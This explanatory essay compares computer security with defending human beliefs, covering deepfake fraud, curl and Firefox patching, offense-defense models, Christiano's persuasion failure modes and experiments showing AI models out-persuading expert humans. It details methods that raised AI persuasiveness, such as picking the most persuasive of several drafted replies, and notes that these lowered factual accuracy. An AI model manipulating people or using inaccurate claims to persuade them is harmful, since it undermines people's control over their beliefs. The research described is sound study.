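# Cognitive security and computer security: which defenses carry over from software to human beliefs

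## Cognitive security, computer security and the balance between attack and defense

Cognitive security is the ability of people to keep control of their beliefs and decisions when others try to influence them. The name comes from computer security, the protection of machines, networks and data against misuse. Those who adopted it mostly hoped that some methods of computer security would also work for protecting beliefs. Interest grew in the 2020s, as AI systems became able to write persuasive text, imitate voices and faces, and hold long conversations with millions of people.

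Two incidents show the difference between the fields. Around 2000, older versions of Microsoft's Internet Information Server, a program that delivers web pages, mishandled certain encoded characters. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) explained that an attacker who knew this could gain an administrator's powers and download files of credit card numbers. The attack required no action from the machine's users. Microsoft issued a patch, and the attack stopped working on servers whose owners installed it.

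Scammers used live deepfakes, computer-generated imitations of real people, to pose as the chief financial officer and other staff of the engineering firm Arup on a video call. They persuaded a finance employee to wire 25.6 million dollars in 15 transfers. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2026) recounts the case in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* and notes that the victim was a typical finance professional with none of the usual signs of vulnerability. There was no equivalent of a software patch for the weakness the scammers exploited.

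### The vocabulary of attack and defense

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its owner would not want. In the server case, it was the faulty handling of characters. An exploit is a specific input or method that uses a vulnerability, such as a web request containing those characters. A patch is a change to the system that removes the vulnerability. Defenders also use sandboxes, which are closed-off environments where they can run a suspicious program without risk to anything outside, and red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find its vulnerabilities before hostile attackers do.

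People, like software, have vulnerabilities. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (Huang and Zhu, 2023) sorts them by the mental process they affect. Attention is limited, so an attacker can hide a real intrusion among many false alarms. Memory fades, so phishing (messages that pose as a trusted sender to obtain a click, a password or money) works better on people who seldom see it. People defer to authority, so an attacker poses as the system administrator. Most of these traits are useful in other situations. The Arup employee trusted the faces and voices of colleagues, which is sensible on nearly every working day, so "flaw" is a less accurate word for a person's vulnerability than for a server's.

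People disagree about how literally to take the comparison. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) recommended an essay by K. Melton that models the mind as a stack of layers, much like an IT system. In Melton's scheme, most exploits act on a fast, automatic layer that interprets sights and sounds before a person is aware of them and can trigger behavior without deliberate thought. Some of Schneier's readers replied that comparisons between brains and computers confuse more than they clarify. One raised the more practical worry that testing people for such weaknesses can itself turn into manipulation, a problem red teams don't face when they attack a server.

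Much influence is harmless, so manipulation needs its own definition. Persuasion is any attempt to change a belief or action by communication, honest or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting their biases instead of giving good reasons. The boundary is hard to draw in practice. Cybenko and colleagues concede that education is also a way of managing what people perceive, and that it is difficult to separate advertising from planting false news to move a share price. The boundary is clearer on a server, where an administrator decides who may do what and anything else is an intrusion. Nobody keeps a list of permissions for a mind, and few people would want one, since they correct many of their mistakes by listening to others.

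The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with defending, given equal skill and resources. Where it favors offense, a small attacker can do great harm to a large defender. New technology can shift the balance in different directions for software and for minds. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its then-unreleased model Claude Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*, Vincent Ginis and Sam Klein noted that organizations had formed a coalition to protect software from such threats, and called for a similar one for cognitive security. The software coalition has the easier job, because defenders can fix a newly found flaw in a program. They cannot remove a newly found weakness in human judgment, so its discovery mostly helps attackers.

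Attackers of minds are not necessarily winning already. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reports a continuing debate over whether misleading content has much effect at scale, since it may make up only a small part of what people read and watch. Experiments on how far AI systems can shift people's views bear directly on this question.

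### From semantic attacks to cognitive security

The idea predates the term "cognitive security". On 25 August 2000, the press release distributor Internet Wire received a forged email that appeared to come from Emulex, a maker of storage equipment. According to the email, the chief executive had resigned and the company would restate its earnings. Internet Wire published the news without checking it, financial news services passed it on, and the share price fell from $113 to $43 within hours of the start of trading. The shares regained nearly all of the loss by the end of the day, but investors had already traded more than three million of them at the false price.

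Schneier (2000), in *Semantic Attacks*, saw the hoax as part of a third wave of attacks on networks. In a scheme he took from the military analyst Martin Libicki, physical attacks target computers and wires, syntactic attacks target the operating logic of software, and semantic attacks target the way people assign meaning to what they read. Schneier predicted that semantic attacks would become the most serious of the three, and that digital signatures and other authentication methods would not be enough to stop them.

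The Emulex hoax is an awkward case for that prediction. Internet Wire could have stopped it with ordinary authentication, by confirming who had sent the email. Schneier also notes that the people who lost the most had preprogrammed orders to sell, so some of the damage passed through machines that held no beliefs. Still, one amateur briefly erased about 2.5 billion dollars of market value with a single email.

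George Cybenko and colleagues discussed the same case in a 2002 magazine article, *Cognitive hacking*, and in a longer chapter in 2003. They define a cognitive hack as an attack through an information system that succeeds only if it changes what users perceive and then what they do. They also explained why existing theory did not cover such attacks. Since 1981 computer security had recognized three threats, which were the unauthorized disclosure, modification and withholding of information. The man behind the Emulex hoax did none of these, because he submitted a press release to a company whose business was to publish them.

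Their definition of cognitive hacking is not entirely consistent. In one passage they define it as gaining access to, or breaking into, a computer system to change a user's behavior. A few lines later they include fraud and propaganda on the web even when nobody breaks into a system, and this wider definition is the one that lasted.

Rand Waltzman, a former program manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was using the phrase "cognitive security" by September 2015, in the Information Professionals Association's *Weaponization of the Information Environment*. He used it again in April 2017 in testimony to a U.S. Senate subcommittee, printed in *Senate Hearing 115-426*. His best example is a variation on the denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with empty messages until it fails. In December 2011, opponents of the Russian government used a Twitter hashtag to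 share instructions for a planned demonstration. Government supporters flooded the hashtag with ten automated junk messages a second. Twitter's servers kept running, and Twitter did not step in because the messages broke none of its rules. The protesters could no longer find their instructions, and their operation collapsed.

Waltzman distinguished cognitive security from computer security in three ways. Cognitive security deals with the deception of large groups rather than a few individuals. Its concern is influence as the goal, whereas in computer security deception is a way into a machine. It would also rest on formal, quantitative measurement, while computer security had discussed tricking people in looser terms. By this account, the Arup fraud falls largely outside cognitive security because it had one victim and its goal was a bank transfer.

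In May 2026, Steinhardt defined cognitive security as "the ability of humans to maintain control over their beliefs and actions". He has in mind AI systems that could argue people into arbitrary positions, blackmail them or produce very convincing falsehoods, and he proposes a program of evaluations to detect such effects. He also includes users who develop delusions over long conversations with a chatbot, a harm that can occur without an attacker. "Control" in this definition can only be judged against a baseline of ordinary influence, because parents, friends, teachers and advertisers have always helped shape what people believe.

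### Definitions that compete

Military and academic authors use "cognitive security" in senses that differ from Steinhardt's. Allred and colleagues collected several of these definitions. West Point's Cognitive Security Research Lab uses the term to mean maintaining rational decision-making under adversarial conditions. NATO's Allied Command Transformation prefers "cognitive resilience" and includes protecting military capabilities and decisions from manipulation. Other researchers use "cognitive security" to mean computer defenses that imitate human thinking.

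Huang and Zhu describe cognitive security as an organization's use of people, policies, processes and technologies to withstand attacks on human weaknesses, and so protect a larger system of people and machines. Their cases include the Sony breach of 2011, in which intruders took the personal data of 77 million PlayStation customers while security staff were busy with a denial-of-service attack. Huang and Zhu write that defenders don't need to prevent every deception, as long as they break the attack at some point before it does its damage.

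In *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, Yin and Heng of Stanford return the focus to the individual. They want to protect processes such as perception, reasoning and judgment from unauthorized access and "hazardous influence". A 2026 conference paper, *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security*, uses nearly the same wording. Yin and Heng also plan a public inventory of vulnerabilities, modeled on the one software engineers keep. It would list product features that can be abused, which a manufacturer can change before release, rather than weaknesses in the people who use the products.

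Who counts as secure depends on the definition. The Arup employee saw and heard what looked like several colleagues making a request. The decision to pay was arguably rational on that evidence, and if so, the employee would largely pass West Point's test. But the employee clearly lost control of the decision in Steinhardt's sense. Under Huang and Zhu's definition, security would depend on whether a later check stopped the transfer. Allred and colleagues complain that the broadest definitions give no way to measure how secure anyone is. That seems fair, since a word like "hazardous" doesn't specify what to measure.

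### Why the balance matters for aligned AI

An aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want, while an unaligned AI pursues some other goal. If researchers learn to build aligned systems but a few unaligned ones also exist, how well the aligned systems can compete with the unaligned ones depends partly on how easily an opponent can attack the people the aligned systems serve.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the standard version of the optimistic case in 2019. In his example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%, divided into 99 groups that each have as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the hundred parties can expect a hundredth of the influence over the long-run future, so humans together can expect to keep 99% of it.

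The argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, depends on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, a human group with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. The assumption is easy to satisfy when the strategy is making money, because an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account.

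The assumption is that humans have an equally good strategy available, so they need not wait and copy each move. It still fails if an attack takes few enough resources and is decisive enough. If a party with 1% of the resources could destroy the other side in a single surprise strike, it would end up with everything, even though the other side could have struck first. Christiano treats the assumption as a good approximation, not as strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The first is a failure to align AI at all, and two of the others concern minds.

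He calls one of them "persuasion as fragility". If an aligned AI takes as its goal whatever a certain person wants, an opponent can change what the person wants, without defeating the AI or harming the person, and the AI will then faithfully serve the new wish. An AI that wants only to make paperclips does not have this weakness, because its goal does not depend on anyone's state of mind. The aligned side therefore has to defend something that the paperclip maker does not.

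Christiano replies that people could stop talking to others except in tightly controlled settings that keep the risk of manipulation low. This defense is technically easy, easier than protecting human bodies from engineered plagues, but he is troubled by what people would lose. They might accept physical isolation from dangerous things, but cutting themselves off from other people would be a far greater loss, and they may refuse. Any estimate of the offense-defense balance for minds has to include that loss. Isolation would also interfere with a goal in his own argument. Humans wanted flexible influence so that they could work out their values later, and people do that largely by talking to one another.

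The other failure, "asymmetric persuasion", requires no unaligned AI. Some values may be easier to argue people into than others. Christiano's example contrasts a simple ideology, such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", with values that are subtle and hard to state. People who hold the simple ideology can gain influence through persuasion in a way that people who hold the subtle values cannot match. If one of the hundred equal parties has an easily taught ideology and wins over a tenth of what the other 99 control, its share rises from 1% to 10.9%, and the others have no equally effective way to win the difference back. Isolation is a poor remedy because a group that withdraws from the argument keeps its own members but leaves everyone else exposed to the persuaders.

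Christiano considers this failure more important than fragility because it can do harm before powerful AI exists, but he is also less sure that it is always a failure. He has some sympathy with the result when people change their values through kinds of argument and deliberation he approves of, but not when a machine searches through every possible argument until it finds one that happens to convince them.

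He adds that besides copying, a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful. This is a strong defense against theft or violence, but to use it against persuasion, the majority would first have to distinguish manipulation from honest argument. If it mistook honest argument for manipulation, it would prevent people from changing one another's minds for good reasons.

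## What defenders of software can do that defenders of minds cannot

Telling manipulation from honest argument is hard, but defenders of software can often avoid the equivalent problem. If they can change a server so that hostile web requests no longer work, they don't have to recognize every one. They can make such changes because they can inspect a system by reading its code and watching it run, copy it exactly, restore it to an earlier state, modify it, and distribute the modification to every other copy.

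The table shows which of these operations each of four common methods needs. "Helps" means that defenders can use the method without the operation but take a larger risk, as an administrator does by installing a patch without first making a backup.

| Method | Inspect | Copy | Restore | Modify | Distribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one machine | needs | helps | helps | needs | no |
| Sandboxing | needs | needs | needs | no | no |
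| Red-teaming | helps | needs this or restore | needs this or copy | no | no |
| Security updates | helps | helps | helps | needs | needs |
| *Possible with a person?* | from outside only | no | no | slowly, with consent | no, each person learns separately |

Sandboxing and red-teaming lose the most effectiveness when the system is a person, because they depend on copying the system or restoring it to an earlier state. Companies send their staff simulated phishing emails, which is a kind of red-teaming, but they cannot undo the effect on the people they trick.

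### One flaw from discovery to rollout

Curl is a free tool that other programs use to transfer data over the internet. In *How I made a heap overflow in curl*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2023), described a serious vulnerability he had introduced himself. Curl can send its traffic through a proxy, an intermediary computer. When it does, it can either look up the destination's address itself or pass the destination's name to the proxy. The proxy protocol allows names of up to 255 bytes, so curl switched to looking up the address itself if a name was longer.

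In February 2020 Stenberg rewrote this part of the program so that it could pause while it waited for a slow proxy. Each time it resumed, it reset the variable that recorded who should look up the name, so the switch was lost. Curl then copied the overlong name into a block of memory that could be too small for it, and any excess overwrote neighboring memory. An attacker who controlled a website could cause this by redirecting curl to an address with a very long name.

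The flaw went unnoticed for 1,315 days, although the project repeatedly ran tools that analyze code for errors. A contributor, Jay Satiro, reported it on 30 September 2023 and wrote the patch, which makes curl return an error when the name is too long. The developers added a test for this situation and, according to the project's advisory, *CVE-2023-38545* (2023), released the corrected version on 11 October. By Stenberg's count, curl ran in more than twenty billion installations.

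A 2026 project on the Firefox browser shows the reproduction and testing steps more clearly. After exploring one part of the browser for twenty minutes, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 reported a vulnerability. A researcher at Anthropic reproduced it in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, and two colleagues then confirmed it. For work on patches, Anthropic built tools that checked whether the original bug still occurred and whether the rest of the program still worked, which engineers call a regression test. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

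Mozilla then ran the search on many disposable virtual machines at once, each looking for bugs in a single file. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, it reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and fixing the bugs still took long days of work even though finding them now took little effort.

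### The same steps on a person

Suppose that Arup wanted to do the same for the employee who fell for the deepfake call.

Finding the flaw is the first step that doesn't carry over from software to minds. Stenberg found the bug impossible to miss when he reread his code, but an employee's judgment has no source code to read. An investigator can interview the employee, who may not know what settled the decision. Any one of the familiar faces, the caller's seniority or the presence of several colleagues could have been enough to persuade them. To separate these causes, the investigator would have to restage the call with one element changed.

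But the employee remembers the first call, so the second call doesn't repeat the same test. Calling another employee doesn't repeat it either, because people differ. Experimenters handle this by randomly assigning many people to different versions of a message and comparing the averages. This is a good way to learn what influences people in general, but not what went wrong in one person's decision.

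Human weaknesses are even harder to fix. Satiro's patch changed how curl handles names that are too long and left shorter names alone. Deference to senior colleagues can't be corrected so selectively, because the same habit makes an employee follow both real and forged instructions. Arup can tell its staff to distrust unexpected video calls about money, but they then have to remember the advice and recognize when it applies.

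Suppose Arup trains an employee to spot forged requests, and the employee refuses the next one. Arup still has no regression test, which would check whether the training had damaged anything else. Engineers can write down what a browser should do and check it automatically, but nobody has a list of everything a person ought to believe and do. The training may also have made the employee slower to pay honest suppliers, less willing to help a colleague in trouble, or overconfident about spotting fakes. Some of these effects would appear only at home, where an employer shouldn't be monitoring anyone. An administrator can also undo a faulty patch by reinstalling the old version. An employee who has become too suspicious may learn to trust again, but that is a further change and doesn't restore their earlier state of mind.

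A software fix can be rolled out widely because the copies of a program are alike. One corrected version of curl, for example, serves a vast number of machines. People differ in what they know, which sources they trust and how attentive they are, so the same lesson affects them differently.

Defenders of software can patch a server once its owner agrees, because the server has no interests of its own. Defenders of minds need consent at every step from the person whose beliefs they want to correct, and an employer's permission is not enough. Someone whom a manipulator has already convinced may well refuse, because they decide whether to accept a correction with the same judgment that the defender wants to correct. Overriding that refusal would take away the person's control over their own beliefs, which cognitive security exists to protect.

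### Software that nobody can patch

Comparing people with Firefox makes software look easier to fix than it often is, because many machines never receive available patches. Invicti, a security vendor, expected vulnerable copies of curl to remain online for years after the fix. Old industrial controllers and medical devices are harder to patch because the maker may have stopped supporting the software, the owner may be unable to halt the machine for an update, or the changed device may need a regulator's approval.

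Delay in patching has also become more dangerous. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025), Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned that defenders could no longer count on having time to patch a vulnerability after it became known. They speculated that organizations might use AI to write their own patches without waiting for the vendor. Such patches might be incorrect or incompatible with the rest of the system, which are the problems regression tests are meant to catch.

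When owners cannot patch a machine, they rely on compensating controls, which are protections placed around the flawed system. They may move the machine to a separate network, admit only the few kinds of traffic it needs, and watch for anything unusual. Two of the curl advisory's four recommendations were to install corrected code. The other two were a simple compensating control, which was to stop using the risky proxy setting so that attackers could not reach the flaw, even though it remained in the code.

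Compensating controls also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox, so an attacker who breaks the code that displays a page still has to escape the sandbox. Anthropic spent about $4,000 having Claude try to turn the Firefox bugs it had reported into working attacks. Claude succeeded in two cases, and both attacks worked only in a test environment where the researchers had removed the sandbox and some other protections.

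A person is more like the old controller than like Firefox. Arup could have required a second employee to call the finance chief on a known number before any large transfer. This rule would not have changed the victim's judgment, but it could have kept the scammers from getting any money even after they had completely convinced the victim.

A factory controller needs only a few kinds of message, so its owner can block the rest and lose little. People lose far more when they are isolated, as Christiano feared. Compensating controls also need a point at which someone can stop an action. A bank can stop a transfer, but there is no similar point at which someone can stop a person from changing their mind about a vaccine or a war.

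If defenders can't close a hole, they can still limit how long an attack does damage. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) distinguishes spending on prevention from spending on response in a mathematical model. Prevention lowers the chance that a compromise begins but doesn't shorten one that has begun, while response makes compromises end sooner. In an experiment that varied the attacker's costs, the best plan when those costs were lowest put all the additional investment into response. The model concerns computers, but the Emulex hoax followed a similar course. The correction ended the damage quickly, though too late for investors who had already sold.

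### Defenses that people already have

People also have defenses that ordinary software lacks. Curl followed its rules when it handled a very long name that would have looked odd to a human reader. A person can doubt a message for reasons nobody specified in advance, put off a decision, or ask a friend.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that such checks are a basic part of human communication. Speakers often benefit from being believed whether or not they tell the truth. If listeners believed everything, deception might harm them more than listening helped them. People still communicate, which suggests that they calibrate their trust well enough to benefit from communicating on average. The paper calls the mental abilities behind this "epistemic vigilance", watchfulness about whether a source is competent and honest.

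Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. The paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still keep track of one another, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when someone moves erratically. Similarly, a listener can understand a claim without accepting it, and may be judging the speaker while still working out what the speaker means.

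A well-known experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seems to show the opposite. They gave participants invented facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true, which suggests that people believe a statement before they check it.

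Sperber and colleagues object that nothing in the participants' lives depended on what a Monishna was, so they had no reason to make the effort to doubt it. A 2005 experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used a similar design with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and automatic acceptance disappeared. The objection is convincing, but if people make less effort to doubt claims that seem irrelevant, an attacker can plant a false claim before it matters to them and use it later.

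People's vigilance can also lapse. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* lists biases and inattention among the standard explanations for why normally careful people come to hold badly supported beliefs. It describes a community of believers that did not welcome dissenters and made it hard for even a neutral observer to get into its officially public meetings. Asking others for advice is a weak defense for someone whose acquaintances all belong to such a group.

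It's also unclear how far the evolutionary argument applies to AI. It implies that vigilance has worked well enough, on average, between people, but that is weak evidence about a machine that can test arguments on millions of listeners and keep the ones that work.

Education can strengthen these defenses. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a randomized trial with 151 participants in which one lesson on thinking and verifying first improved a measure of cognitive security by 7.9%. This gain is modest compared with a patch that removes a flaw entirely. But a person who has learned to ask who benefits from a message can apply that question to tricks no teacher has seen, while the curl patch won't fix the next bug in curl.

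### Whether more effort favors the defender

People may be harder to defend than software today, but the balance between attack and defense could change as both sides put in more effort. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies this possibility for armies and software, and gives the example of a wall along a border. A wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go around the shorter one.

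Their software model concerns zero days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. Suppose a system has *N* vulnerabilities. The attacker spends effort *A* on looking for them and the defender spends *D*, and one unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average. Each side searches at random and independently, and no new vulnerabilities appear during the search. The attacker keeps only those that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero days is:

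$$E[S] = \min\{N,A\} \times \frac{N-\min\{N,D\}}{N}$$

When attackers and defenders put equal effort into finding software vulnerabilities, increasing that effort first helps the attacker and then the defender, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. For example, if a system has ten vulnerabilities and each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero days, because the two sides seldom find the same ones. The expected number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten.

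In April 2026 Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argued that Firefox's defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. Its main reason was that engineers designed Firefox in modules so that people could reason about whether each part is correct. Mozilla had also seen no AI-discovered bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Even for software, the claim depends on people being able to understand the code, and Mozilla warned that AI-written code could grow too complex for that. Two weeks later Mozilla acknowledged that latent bugs remained.

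For minds, the trouble begins with an assumption that looks harmless in software. In the formula, every vulnerability that the defender finds is one that the attacker can no longer use. Psychologists have known about deference to authority for a long time, and it still works on people. The formula can allow for this if the defender closes each discovered weakness only with probability *c*. The last factor then becomes 1 − *c* × min{*N*, *D*}/*N*. This extension is not part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper, which leaves phishing and other social engineering to future work. With ten weaknesses and equal effort, it gives these results:

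| Weaknesses each side finds | Left to the attacker if the defender closes all it finds | If it closes half | If it closes a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

If defenders close half or fewer of the weaknesses they find, equal increases in effort by both sides never reduce the number left to the attacker. Nobody has measured this share, *c*, for people, but the failed steps in the Arup example suggest it is low.

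The number of vulnerabilities, *N*, may not make sense for minds. Nobody designed human judgment in modules so that others could check it. People may reason well in the situations they are used to and poorly in almost all others, in which case a defender could never finish listing their weaknesses. New technologies and events also keep creating unfamiliar situations, while the model assumes that no new vulnerabilities appear.

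Garfinkel and Dafoe describe another kind of conflict that may fit manipulation better. A warship defends itself by firing interceptors at incoming missiles. Suppose it fires one at each missile, each interceptor works 90% of the time, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average, and a hundred produce ten. Doubling both sides' missiles doubles the hits. The defender could escape this only by filling the air so completely that nothing could pass, but its interceptors would get in one another's way long before then. Similarly, a person or filter that stops nine in ten manipulative messages will let through ten times as many when ten times as many arrive.

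Greater defensive effort can even create new targets. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model of AI in cybersecurity in which a defender may start with an advantage that shrinks as it invests more, because its investment raises the return on the attacker's. Something similar could happen to a news source or an AI assistant that millions of people rely on for protection, because their reliance would make it much more valuable to corrupt.

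*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders also benefit from the favorable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve only if they pay to reach it. Leading technology companies are likely to invest in defending their software. Arup has a similar reason to protect its payments, but much less reason to protect its employees' political opinions.

Payments are also where defenders of people come closest to closing every hole. A company can list every way money leaves its accounts and put a check on each one, even though it cannot list every way someone might deceive its staff. A new deception does not create a new way for money to leave. The checks still have to work when attackers target the people who carry them out.

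## Measuring how persuasive AI is

Researchers measure attacks on beliefs by comparing groups of people, since they can't test copies of one person. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign participants either to talk with a persuader or to chat about something unrelated, and afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so if the group that talked with the persuader ends at 60 and the control group at 50, the persuader moved people by about ten points.

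An average like this doesn't show how individual participants changed. A ten-point shift could mean that every participant moved ten points, or that one in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement while the others stayed put. The average also doesn't show whether the change will last or whether anyone will act on it. Some researchers therefore contact participants again weeks or months later, or give them a chance to do something that takes a little effort or money, such as signing a petition or donating.

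### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, recording the design and main analyses before collecting data so that they could not pick the best-looking analysis afterwards. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

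The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, had instructions to use facts and evidence in their arguments.

The human persuaders were skilled and had strong reasons to do well. The researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The researchers let the debaters choose the policy positions they expected to argue best and paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The third group was professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The top performer in each group won £1,000.

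| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points above the control group | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while its other leads are estimated from all three opinion experiments combined. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

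The coaching, meant to close this gap, consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

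Limiting the AI to roughly human message length and speed worked much better. Before coaching, debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6, so a small advantage for either side remains possible.

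The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. This is a correlation between 13 averages, and the limits changed length, speed and content all at once, so the experiment doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The practical result may matter more to a defender than the explanation, because a platform can cap the length and speed of messages without deciding which ones are manipulative. An attacker might respond by holding more conversations.

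Participants were poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up. The epistemic vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe seems to have helped them little, at least in a fast conversation with a stranger about policy.

### Actions as well as opinions

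In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. On average, participants who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore describe the AI as more than three times as effective.

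That multiple compares increases over the control group, not total donations. It is also uncertain, because it is calculated by dividing by the canvassers' effect, which has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the AI and the canvassers, 14.7 pence, is more certain.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that evaluators probably can't infer people's actions from measurements of their opinions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates. Talking with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage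 points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving information about the issue changed opinions most but increased signatures least, by 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the methods increased signatures most, by 23.7 points. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effects on opinion and on signing was 0.18. Eight data points can't rule out a moderate relationship, especially when all the strategies did similarly well at getting signatures, but the correlation was also weak in the first experiment, at 0.05 across 15 conditions.

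A likely reason is that the two effects came from different people. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An attacker who wants action may therefore not need to change anyone's mind, and an evaluation that measures only opinions would miss the attack. In the Arup fraud, for example, the scammers needed a transfer and had no use for a lasting change in the employee's beliefs.

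### What raises persuasiveness, and the cost in accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) investigated which features of a model make it persuasive, using 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversing with a model moved people's opinions 41 to 52% further than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

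Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

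The researchers also trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved. Someone with modest resources could do the same, without the restrictions large companies place on their models. The method helped the leading commercial models much less, by about 0.6 points on average.

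More persuasive AI was also less accurate. The researchers used an AI system to help check 466,769 claims and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, they rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When they instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining every persuasive feature would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in conversations that combined these features were inaccurate.

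The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes factual claims very quickly may simply get more of them wrong.

Persuasion scores are hard to interpret as measurements of manipulation because a ten-point shift counts the same whether it was produced by sound arguments, which are not manipulation, or by invented statistics. Counting false claims only partly separates the two cases, because a persuader can mislead people with selected true facts, and a false claim may play no part in changing someone's mind.

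### Elections and lasting effects

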